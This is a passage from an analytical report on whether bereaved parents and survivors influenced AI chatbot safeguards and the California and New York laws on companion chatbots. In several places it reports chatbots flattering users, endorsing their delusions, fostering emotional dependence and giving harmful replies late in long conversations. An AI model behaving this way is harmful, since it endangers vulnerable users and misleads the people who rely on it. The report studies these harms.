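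In arguing that the expected wave of patients never arrived, Torous also overlooks how easily extra cases could go unnoticed. A region of a million people would normally have about 250 first psychotic episodes a year, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 16. If chatbots caused one extra case per 100,000 people each year, the region would have ten more, and its psychiatrists would probably not notice. The same rate among 800 million users would mean 8,000 extra cases a year. The harm could therefore be too rare for any clinic to detect and still affect enough people to fill many support groups.

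### The studies that would settle it

A few hospitals could find out how often people in these crises had been using chatbots by asking every patient admitted with psychosis or after a suicide attempt the same questions about chatbot use. They would also ask permission to read the chat logs. Living patients can usually supply their own logs. When a patient has died, researchers may need the company's help, and Megan Garcia's fight to see her son's last messages suggests they might not get it.

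A randomized trial could test whether chatbots make an illness worse. It would be unethical to give patients a chatbot that agrees with their delusions, but researchers could offer a random half of patients help with limiting their chatbot use during an acute episode. The doctors in the drug-induced mania case recommend considering such restrictions. If those patients recovered faster than patients who received only the usual care, that would be strong evidence that chatbot use had been slowing recovery.

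A company could run a much larger trial by giving a more cautious model to a random half of the users who show early signs of delusion. It would have to track the health of both halves for months. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk builds over days or weeks, so testing single replies would miss much of it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65%. It did not report whether the people who received the better replies were healthier.

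Testing whether chatbots cause mental illness in users with no psychiatric history would take far more participants. Researchers would need to compare heavy users with lighter users who had similar sleep, drug use, loneliness and family history at the start. Among 50,000 heavy users, about 12 or 13 would normally have a first psychotic episode in a year. If chatbots doubled the risk, about 25 would, which would rarely happen by chance. Reliably detecting a 10% increase would take about three million heavy users, and only the AI companies have that many.

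Researchers could make the comparison fairer by studying changes that companies impose on everyone. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, millions of people switched models without choosing to. Researchers could compare hospital admissions among heavy users before and after that date, and use light users to account for anything else that changed. They would need each user's hours of use, model version, memory settings, and the dates and types of any safety flags.

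Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized reports of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported an injury. These reports would help researchers find out which conversations tend to go wrong, but not whether chatbots start illness, because nobody can match an anonymous chat to a hospital admission. Researchers could answer that question only if users consented to an independent body linking their chatbot and medical records and removing their names before sharing the data.

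## Have the groups changed what AI companies do?

OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta have all announced new chatbot safeguards since 2024, sometimes on the same day as a lawsuit or a hearing. These announcements don't prove that pressure from parents and survivors is working, because the companies were also hearing from regulators, journalists, investors and their own staff, and OpenAI says it had already started some of the work.

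### Telling influence from coincidence

The groups have influenced a safeguard if, without them, the company would have introduced it later, made it weaker or never introduced it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so the evidence is circumstantial. The order of events can rule out some claims of influence, since a lawsuit can't have caused a safeguard that the company announced before it was filed. A claim is stronger when the safeguard matches a demand that few others were making, and weaker when a regulator, a competitor or a business plan would explain the change just as well.

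The companies' own explanations are limited evidence of why they made changes. A company that credits a lawsuit for a new safeguard comes close to admitting that the old product was unsafe, so its silence about a suit is little evidence that the suit had no effect. Companies also have a reason to credit doctors, whose involvement reassures customers.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a useful comparison because Etienne Brisson had only just begun looking for other cases and nobody had yet sued OpenAI over a death. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users, AI experts and former executives had complained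 that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to let more users test future versions before release. It later said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch checks.

OpenAI therefore didn't need an organized campaign to act within days. However, this fault irritated many users, and the company could fix it by going back to a model it already had. Checking ages or turning teenagers away costs more and pleases fewer customers. A fast response is weak evidence of the groups' influence, but the groups may still have mattered for the more expensive changes.

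### OpenAI before and after the Raines sued

On August 4, 2025, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company announced reminders to take a break during long sessions and acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also said it was working with more than 90 physicians and setting up an advisory group. The Raines filed their lawsuit three weeks later, so it can't have prompted any of this. Survivors' stories might have, but OpenAI didn't mention them.

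OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on August 26, the day the Raines sued. The company wrote that it "had planned to share more after our next major update" but "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to share more right away. Edwards (2025) noted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that the statement followed a New York Times report on the suit. OpenAI didn't name Adam Raine and may have had other cases in mind too, but this is the only time it has come close to saying that a family's tragedy changed its schedule.

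OpenAI also conceded in the statement that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke the company's rules after many more messages. This concession was important to the Raines' case. OpenAI promised to fix the problem and to introduce parental controls soon.

It is harder to tell whether the suit changed what OpenAI planned to build. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company wrote that the work was "already underway" and that it had begun building features for families earlier in the year. Its August 4 list of changes had not included parental controls. Companies often keep unfinished features quiet, so OpenAI may already have been planning the controls, but outsiders have only its word for that.

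OpenAI clearly changed its policy on involving the police. On August 26, it wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy. On September 16, the day of the Senate hearing, it wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it might involve the police if a teenager was in acute distress and it couldn't reach a parent. It also let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had spent the previous two weeks expanding its talks with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. The suit and the coming hearing probably made those talks more urgent, though any of the people OpenAI consulted could have suggested the change.

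OpenAI released the parental controls on September 29. A parent and teenager must link their accounts before the parent can turn off features such as memory and voice. If OpenAI's system detects possible signs of self-harm, a small team reviews the conversation and may alert the parents by email, text message and phone notification. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but ChatGPT then notifies their parents.

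In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI credited Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware with helping inform its approach. The attorneys general, who are their states' chief legal officers, had unusual power over OpenAI because they were reviewing its plan to restructure. Common Sense Media is an ally of the bereaved parents, so its involvement is the clearest record of their side helping to shape a safeguard. But the parents themselves were unenthusiastic about the controls, which Matthew Raine considered the very minimum.

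### The work with clinicians

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or giving advice. Clinicians found that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania or similar problems, 52% fewer in those involving suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those involving emotional reliance on the chatbot. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so these figures depend partly on who did the rating.

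OpenAI's automated tests gave a more favorable result. In deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 scored 92% for compliance with the company's rules, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. These results aren't directly comparable with the clinicians', who had measured the update against GPT-4o. Still, 27% is low for a model that OpenAI had presented in August as better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, although the earlier model would have done better in ordinary use.

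Survivors had complained that ChatGPT endorsed false beliefs, and OpenAI then told its models to avoid doing so. But researchers and journalists had made the same complaint, and OpenAI began working with clinicians on distress before the first lawsuit over a death. The groups may have led OpenAI to give delusions a higher priority, but its announcements don't show that they did.

### Loosening the rules for adults

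Two weeks before describing that update, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT too restrictive in order to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*, he said OpenAI would now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" and offer erotica to verified adults from December. After critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

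These plans make it harder to tell why OpenAI introduced age prediction, which it announced on the day of the Senate hearing and began introducing in January 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and the age the user gave. Adults it wrongly restricts can send a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that the system would protect teenagers and give adults more freedom. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) linked the launch to the planned adult content.

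The Raines had asked a court to make OpenAI verify ages, and Megan Garcia wanted age verification too. But a company that wanted to sell erotica to adults would have needed a way to identify children even if no parent had complained. The hearing may have affected when OpenAI announced the system, but it is much less certain that OpenAI built it because of the parents.

OpenAI delayed the adult mode twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the shelving to opposition from staff, investors and advisers. OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Survivors had been warning about attachment for a year, so their arguments may have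 reached the staff and advisers who objected, but the reports don't credit the survivors. It is unclear how far OpenAI has relaxed its other restrictions on adults.

### Trusted contacts, violent accounts and a ChatGPT for teenagers

Most of OpenAI's new safeguards protect minors. One exception is Trusted Contact, launched on May 7, 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that adults can nominate a friend, relative or caregiver, whom the company may notify after a warning from its automated system and a review by trained staff. OpenAI first raised the idea in its August 2025 statement, and a February 2026 post that also discussed the mental health lawsuits confirmed that the feature was coming. It could have helped someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from her family, but only if she had agreed to set it up. Someone like Allan Brooks might not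 have thought to do so, since he had no reason to expect a crisis when he first asked about pi.

In July 2026, OpenAI added a note to its parental-controls announcement, including the German edition, *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025). The note said OpenAI would now alert parents with linked accounts if it banned their teenager's account for violent activity. Three months earlier, the Tumbler Ridge families had sued OpenAI for not reporting the attacker's account. The alert addresses much the same failure, so it is one of the more plausible examples of influence. But the shooting was shocking enough that OpenAI might have added the alert without being sued.

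ChatGPT for Teens followed on August 18. It combines existing protections with new ones, and OpenAI automatically places users in it if they say they are between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. It suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

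Parts of ChatGPT for Teens closely match what the parents had argued. Garcia had told senators that chatbots win children over by seeming human. In *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), OpenAI's head of child development said her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. Another executive said the product should be safe even when parents don't use the controls, which addresses the complaint that OpenAI had left too much to families. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) noted that the company faced a string of lawsuits over young people.

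OpenAI presented the product mainly as a tool for learning. Ortutay pointed out that a version built for homework could help OpenAI get into schools, and this commercial motive is enough to explain the study features without the parents' campaign. The ban on implying that the chatbot has feelings is harder to explain commercially, because it makes the product less attractive to some teenagers. Psychologists had also warned about emotional dependence, but the parents had given OpenAI's lawyers a reason to take the concern seriously.

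### Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors

The strongest candidate for influence is a decision by Character.AI, a much smaller company. On October 29, 2025, it announced that from November 25 it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually reduce the limit. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the ban affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users. eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, confirms that the ban took effect.

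Character.AI had changed its rules for teenagers before. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reported that on the day Garcia sued in October 2024, the company introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors. It can't have built them in a few hours, so it must have started before the suit was filed, possibly because it knew the suit was coming. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that the company later added hourly reminders and planned to show parents which chatbots their children used most. A year after Garcia sued, though, teenagers could still talk to the characters.

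Character.AI attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators. In the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, the company also cited feedback from safety experts and parents, without saying which parents. Futurism noted that the company's blog post never mentioned the lawsuits, and the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TIME that the lawsuits had nothing to do with the timing. He said one factor was research suggesting that long-term use could be unhealthy, and he pointed to work by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy.

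Anand's denial should not count for much, because his company was defending itself in court when he made it. The suits were about the feature it removed. They became more threatening in May 2025, when Judge Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, and the company settled with her and other families less than three months after announcing the ban. On the other hand, the announcement came five months after Conway's ruling. Ending the chats could also prevent future claims, but it did not reduce the company's liability for harm that had allegedly already happened.

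The regulators' inquiry fits the timing better. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission was examining how the chatbots of seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, affected children. The commission can demand internal records, which gave Character.AI a strong reason to take it seriously. But because the inquiry covered seven companies, it can't by itself explain why Character.AI went further than its peers, as the company said it had. Unlike most of them, Character.AI had built its business on conversations with invented characters, and it was the main target of the early suits over children.

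The proposed federal ban is the least likely cause of the decision. Senators introduced the bill on Tuesday, October 28, one day before the announcement. Anand discussed the decision with Metz, a Bloomberg reporter, that same Tuesday, so the company had already decided. But it may have heard that the bill was coming. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity set up in memory of a 14-year-old girl, told the BBC that Character.AI was acting before regulators forced it to. A federal ban would also help the company now that it had given up its teenage chat users. Anand told TIME that he welcomed the bill, and that it would be sad if those users simply moved to less responsible platforms.

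Anand also gave Metz a business reason, saying the company would have ended teenage chat eventually because it saw the future of AI entertainment as more than conversation. *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand* (themediabrain) described a company trying to win over major studios and build entertainment around their fans. CNN (2025) had reported in July that the company faced fierce competition. This explanation is plausible but not independent of the families, because a studio would probably hesitate to lend its characters to a company that parents were suing over a child's death.

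The families probably brought the ban forward, though regulators and journalists added to the pressure that autumn. Without the suits, Character.AI might have spent several more years adding reminders and filters to teenage chat. The parents also influenced this other pressure. Garcia and Mandi Furniss had testified about Character.AI six weeks before the announcement, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and other reporters were now scrutinizing its chatbots. Even if the inquiry or the press was decisive, the parents would deserve part of the credit.

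Meetali Jain, who represents several of the families, called the ban a "good first step". She told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy, and had not considered how suddenly losing its characters might affect teenagers who had become dependent on them. Replika's users had suffered from a similar sudden change in 2023. Jain also objected that the company had left in place, for adults, the design features that create dependence. The ban may not be permanent. Anand told TIME he was "pretty sure" the company would bring such chats back for minors once the technology was safer.

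### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta acted after Reuters obtained leaked internal guidelines that allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. In October 2025, it announced controls that would let parents block chats with AI characters and see summaries of the topics their teenagers discussed with AI. The leak is enough to explain Meta's response, although Common Sense Media's tests and the senators' questions added to the pressure.

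Google settled with the families alongside Character.AI, but it is unclear whether it changed its own chatbot, Gemini, because of them. Moore and colleagues report that Anthropic, like OpenAI, added restrictions to address mental health problems. Anthropic did so even though the best-known families had sued other companies. It may have wanted to avoid being sued too, or it may have concluded from its own research that restrictions were needed.

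### Advice without a seat

None of these companies appears to have given survivors or bereaved parents a formal role. OpenAI named a council on well-being and AI in October 2025. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) described the members as researchers and experts and listed no survivor or bereaved parent. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) repeated Ars Technica's observation that the eight founding members included no suicide prevention specialist. That omission is odd because OpenAI was fighting the Raines in court at the time.

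The council's influence is limited, since OpenAI says it remains responsible for all decisions. But individual members helped choose which parental controls to build first and adjusted the tone of the alerts that tell parents their child may be in distress. A parent who had missed the signs could have given useful advice on those alerts. OpenAI could reasonably object to giving the Raines a seat on the grounds that it can't easily take confidential advice from people who are suing it or may sue later, but that doesn't rule out other bereaved parents or survivors.

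Allied organizations have had more access to OpenAI. The company consulted Common Sense Media on parental controls, and it names the American Psychological Association among the experts it talks to about age prediction. The association's chief of psychology testified alongside the parents. It is unclear whether OpenAI has met regularly with the Human Line Project.

Neither kind of consultation seems to give participants much access to safety data. Even members of the council didn't know how OpenAI had estimated the number of users with signs of psychosis or mania. The Human Line Project has supplied more information than it has received. Outsiders have learned more about delusional conversations from the chat logs it gave Moore's team, with identifying details removed, than from OpenAI's weekly percentages.

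### Do the safeguards work?

Luke Nicholls's tests with simulated delusions and Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversations both suggest that newer models are safer than GPT-4o. GPT-5-mini also recognized crises more consistently, with a standard deviation of 1.03 points in its crisis scores, compared with 2.26 for GPT-4o. Consistency matters because a model with a good average can still fail badly in one conversation. But GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice best left to professionals. This was especially clear when a user described panic attacks, where it scored 7.64 out of 10 for safe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

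The teenage product has done worse in independent testing. In October 2026, less than two months after ChatGPT for Teens launched, Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk". *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that it failed in five key areas. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, which might incline it towards a harsh verdict, but a year earlier it called OpenAI's parental controls a good starting point, which suggests that it doesn't condemn everything the company does. The rating doesn't measure how often real teenagers run into these failures.

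Less is known about the other safeguards. Parental controls work only for families who link their accounts, and in February 2026 OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement" with them but gave no number. The eight states that sued in October 2026 allege that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to get around, according to Bernard and Hendrix. OpenAI's explanation of age prediction gave no error rates. If 100 of every 1,000 users were minors, and the system correctly identified 90% of the minors and 90% of the adults, it would put 90 minors and 90 adults in the teenage version and miss ten minors. The adults can send a selfie to get out, but the ten minors would be protected only if they gave their real age or their parents had linked accounts.

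### How strong is the case for each change?

The table ranks the main changes by how well the evidence supports the groups' influence.

| Change | Date | Evidence that the groups influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early statement on users in crisis | August 2025 | Strong for the timing, weak for the content |
| Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors | November 2025 | Fairly strong, along with regulators and the press |
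| Parental controls and possible police contact for teenagers at OpenAI | September 2025 | Moderate, mostly for speed |
| Alerts to parents about accounts banned for violence | July 2026 | Moderate |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Moderate for the limits on emotional attachment, weak for the rest |
| Trusted Contact | May 2026 | Weak to moderate |
| Age prediction | January 2026 | Weak, because adult content also required it |
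| Model changes made with clinicians | October 2025 | Weak |
| Meta's parental controls | Announced October 2025 | Weak, because a leak explains them |
| Shelving of ChatGPT's adult mode | March 2026 | Almost none |
| Withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update | April 2025 | None |

The top half of the table is almost entirely protections for minors, which the parents and their lawyers demanded. Adult survivors have achieved less. A model that doesn't endorse delusions would have helped Brooks most, and OpenAI may well have built one without hearing from him.

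Internal documents could strengthen or weaken the case that the groups influenced several of these changes. If OpenAI has a dated plan for parental controls from before August 26, 2025, the Raines can at most have sped them up. OpenAI staff messages from between that day and September 16 would show who wanted the new policy on contacting the police. Character.AI's 2025 board papers would be useful, especially any forecast of what teenage chat would earn and what the lawsuits might cost. Letters from insurers would also help, because an insurer worried about claims could have demanded changes that the company never explained in public.

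The plaintiffs in the California proceeding may obtain some of OpenAI's records, and a trial could make them public. Character.AI's records are more likely to stay private because the company has settled with Garcia. The most revealing document at either company may be a lawyer's memo on how a new safeguard would affect the lawsuits, but courts rarely make a company hand over its lawyers' advice.

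## Have the groups changed the law?

Legislatures publish drafts, votes and lobbyists' letters, so it is easier to trace influence on a law than on a company. A group can get lawmakers to take up a problem, shape the text of a bill, or win votes it would otherwise have lacked. Bereaved parents have clearly helped to put chatbots on lawmakers' agenda. They and their allies have had mixed success in shaping bills, and it is hard to show that they won extra votes. Adult survivors have had much less visible effect.

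The table shows the status of the main American measures in early December 2026 and how strong the evidence is that families or allied groups influenced each one.

| Measure | Status | Agenda | Text | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | Signed in May 2025 | Weak | None found | None found |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Strong | Weak, after late amendments | Unclear |
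| California's AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Strong | Strong, through Common Sense Media | Moderate, but the governor said no |
| California ballot measure | Halted in 2026 | Moderate | Strong, through Common Sense Media | Never reached voters |
| California's SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Signed in September 2026 | Strong | Moderate | Unclear |
| New York's second companion law | Signed in October 2026, in force from January 1, 2027 | Fairly strong | Strong, through Common Sense Media | Unclear |
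| Federal GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee in April 2026, not law | Strong | Unclear | Unclear |

### How SB 243 began and shrank

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, introduced SB 243 on February 3, 2025, just over three months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. Adam Raine died that April, so his case can't have prompted the bill. Garcia called for the bill at a press conference with Padilla and testified at several hearings, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. A later analysis for the California Legislature cited a 17-year-old Texan with autism who had lost about 20 pounds, details that match Mandi Furniss's account of her son. After the Raines sued in August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature to stress the need for safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of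 Chatbot Legislation* also traces lawmakers' interest in chatbots to a series of incidents and lawsuits.

The families had much less control over how the text changed. According to an earlier analysis for the California Legislature, the bill banned reward systems designed to encourage addictive use and required regular audits by independent third parties. Neither provision is in the final law, although Common Sense Media (2025) had endorsed the bill on the day Padilla introduced it.

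Amendments on September 4, a week before the final votes, removed the audits. They also exempted some video games and smart speakers, weakened the notices to users and delayed companies' first reports until July 2027. Some protections for children now applied only if a company actually knew that a user was a minor, so companies could easily avoid them by not asking users' ages. In *SB 243*, Haworth (2025) withdrew Tech Oversight California's support three days later, warning that the bill would give parents "a false sense of protection". Common Sense Media, the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and Mothers Against Media Addiction also withdrew their support.

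CalMatters (2025) reported that the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, had opposed SB 243 but ended up supporting it. TechNet, another trade group, still had concerns about the bill, but later wrote that lawmakers had dropped the audits after "industry engagement". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, cited two unnamed people who said that Padilla's side had consulted the governor's office on recent amendments. Companies and the governor therefore probably had more influence on the final text than the families' allies did. Padilla defended the compromise by arguing that a bill protects nobody unless the governor signs it.

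Garcia still supported the bill when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and she thanked Padilla for acting quickly. Newsom referred to "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech" in his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025).

### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Legislative staff think this definition can include general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. A company must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person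 might otherwise mistake it for a human. These rules cover adults as well as children.

If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. After the amendments, anyone injured by a violation can still sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

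A company can comply with the law by maintaining a protocol, and the law sets no minimum success rate. It therefore doesn't guarantee what Garcia said it would, that a companion chatbot would not be able to speak to a child about suicide. OpenAI says ChatGPT often told Adam Raine to seek help, so a duty to make referrals might have changed little for him. The duty to prevent harmful content could matter more, depending on how strictly judges read it. The annual reports will count referrals, but not the people in danger whom the system missed.

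Allan Brooks would have gained even less. He knew that he was talking to an AI, and the law doesn't mention delusions or flattery.

### Why Newsom vetoed the stricter bill

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging suicide or engaging in sexual exchanges. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually the outside group that proposed it. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that the outcry over young people's cases had helped the bill pass its chamber with votes from both parties. This is the best evidence that the families helped win votes, though a bill's author has a reason to emphasize public support.

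The Raines had urged Newsom to sign AB 1064, but he vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes a message in which he called the harmful conversations "abhorrent" but argued that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products. His reading was plausible, because a language model can produce so many different replies that no developer can rule out every harmful one. If a company's own tests found one dangerous reply in 10,000 conversations, a court might well find that the company could foresee the next. Supporters could answer that such a product isn't ready for children. Newsom also promised to work on another bill the following year.

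Trade groups had made similar arguments. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) objected that the bill's definitions were vague and its standards for what a company should know were unreasonable. The Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, argued that the definition of a companion would cover nearly every AI tool, including educational ones.

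The industry also outspent its opponents. TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, CCIA and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, all lobbied on the two bills and together reported spending about $500,000 in California in the first half of 2025. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California together reported about $95,500. These totals include work on other bills. Fortune (2025) reported Tech Oversight California's estimate that technology companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million in those six months fighting the year's AI bills. The start-up coalition also bought more than two dozen ads against AB 1064, which it said would "hurt classrooms".

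Common Sense Media blamed the veto on this pressure in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The money certainly helped the industry make its case, but Newsom may have needed little persuading, since he had vetoed a broad AI safety bill the year before.

### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

Californians can pass laws by popular vote without the governor's signature. A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI planned a rival measure that largely repeated existing law. Under both measures, whichever got more "yes" votes would prevail, CalMatters (2026) reported.

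On January 9, 2026, the two organizations merged their proposals, which meant that an important ally of the Raines was now working with the company they were suing. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the combined measure would require age checks, ban manipulation through emotional dependency and simulated romance, prohibit advertising aimed at children, and give parents control over their children's use of AI.

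Other child-safety advocates objected to the measure, including the California group Children Now, which complained of loopholes and weak enforcement. One critic told LAist that if voters approved it, lawmakers would need a two-thirds vote to change it, making it hard to respond to new harms. The supporters, who also had to collect 546,651 valid signatures, halted the effort. In the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an industry coalition welcomed the issue's return to the legislature but opposed the new bill unless lawmakers amended it.

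The new bill, SB 1119, built on the measure's framework and also borrowed from AB 1064. Its three authors named it Adam's Law. In *A Victory for Children*, Senator Padilla's office lists its main requirements:

- Companies must assess the risks of a new or substantially changed chatbot before releasing it, and submit to independent audits.
- Only a parent can change the default limits on a child's time, notifications and the chatbot's memory.
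- Companies must take reasonable measures against harmful replies, including encouragement of self-harm, romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from family and friends.
- Families can sue over failures in crisis referrals, notices to parents, default settings or the prevention of harmful replies.

Lawmakers narrowed some of these provisions during the summer. The July draft required a company to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk of any of several serious harms. As passed, the bill requires notice only if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the company knows that the child has already self-harmed. The July draft also let a child who suffered actual harm sue over any violation, while the final bill limits these suits to the four kinds of failure. But those four cover most of what the Raines allege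 against OpenAI, so the families lost less in these negotiations than their allies had lost in 2025. The bill also restored the audits that the industry had removed from SB 243, despite TechNet's objections.

Padilla's office says the bill's authors worked "side by side with families". One of them, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, said in April that she had heard many devastating stories from parents (Assemblymember Wicks's office, 2026). It is harder to identify any wording that parents supplied. The July list of registered supporters includes Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, but no foundation run by a bereaved family and no survivors' group. Parents can influence a bill in private meetings without registering, so the list doesn't rule out a larger role.

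Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026, along with 12 others on children and technology, including a temporary ban on toys with companion chatbots. Wiener (2026), in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, reported that Maria Raine attended the signing with a photograph of Adam. OpenAI supported the law too, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The Raines had kept attention on the issue after the veto, but OpenAI's support probably also made it easier for Newsom to sign.

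### New York and the other states

New York's first companion law gives a rough idea of what lawmakers might have done without the parents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in May 2025 as part of the state budget. WSKG (2025) reported that companies must disclose that their companions aren't human and refer suicidal users to hotlines, much as SB 243 later required. Senator Kristen Gonzalez first introduced the provisions in the 2024 session, according to her office (*Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*, 2025). That session normally ends in June, and Garcia didn't sue until October.

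Gonzalez's office cited recent news stories about chatbots, so publicity may have helped the provisions pass. But the law drew little attention, and children's advocates considered it more protective than SB 243. Basic rules on disclosure and crisis referrals therefore probably didn't depend on a campaign by bereaved parents, though stricter rules may have.

The second New York law is much stricter. Gonzalez developed it with state Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. That announcement also cited the settlements Character.AI and Google had reached with families. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, said lawmakers had to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). More than 20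 organizations and 300 mental health practitioners endorsed the bill, Tech Oversight reported.

Governor Hochul signed New York's youth chatbot safety bill on October 28, 2026, during her re-election campaign. The law bans 12 kinds of chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human, building emotional dependency and encouraging children to keep secrets from adults. Companies must check users' ages, offer at least one way to do so without government ID, and delete the age data afterward (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). These conditions answer part of the privacy objection to age checks. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for a violation, and the state will run a website for complaints (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). Penalties can also include shutting down a chatbot.

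Several other states have passed chatbot laws, but it is unclear what part the families played in most of them. Ambrose sees the many state bills as lawmakers' familiar response to each new technology, which is to try to "protect the children" from it. If Ambrose is right, some of these bills would have been introduced without the parents, though probably later.

### Congress and the fight over state laws

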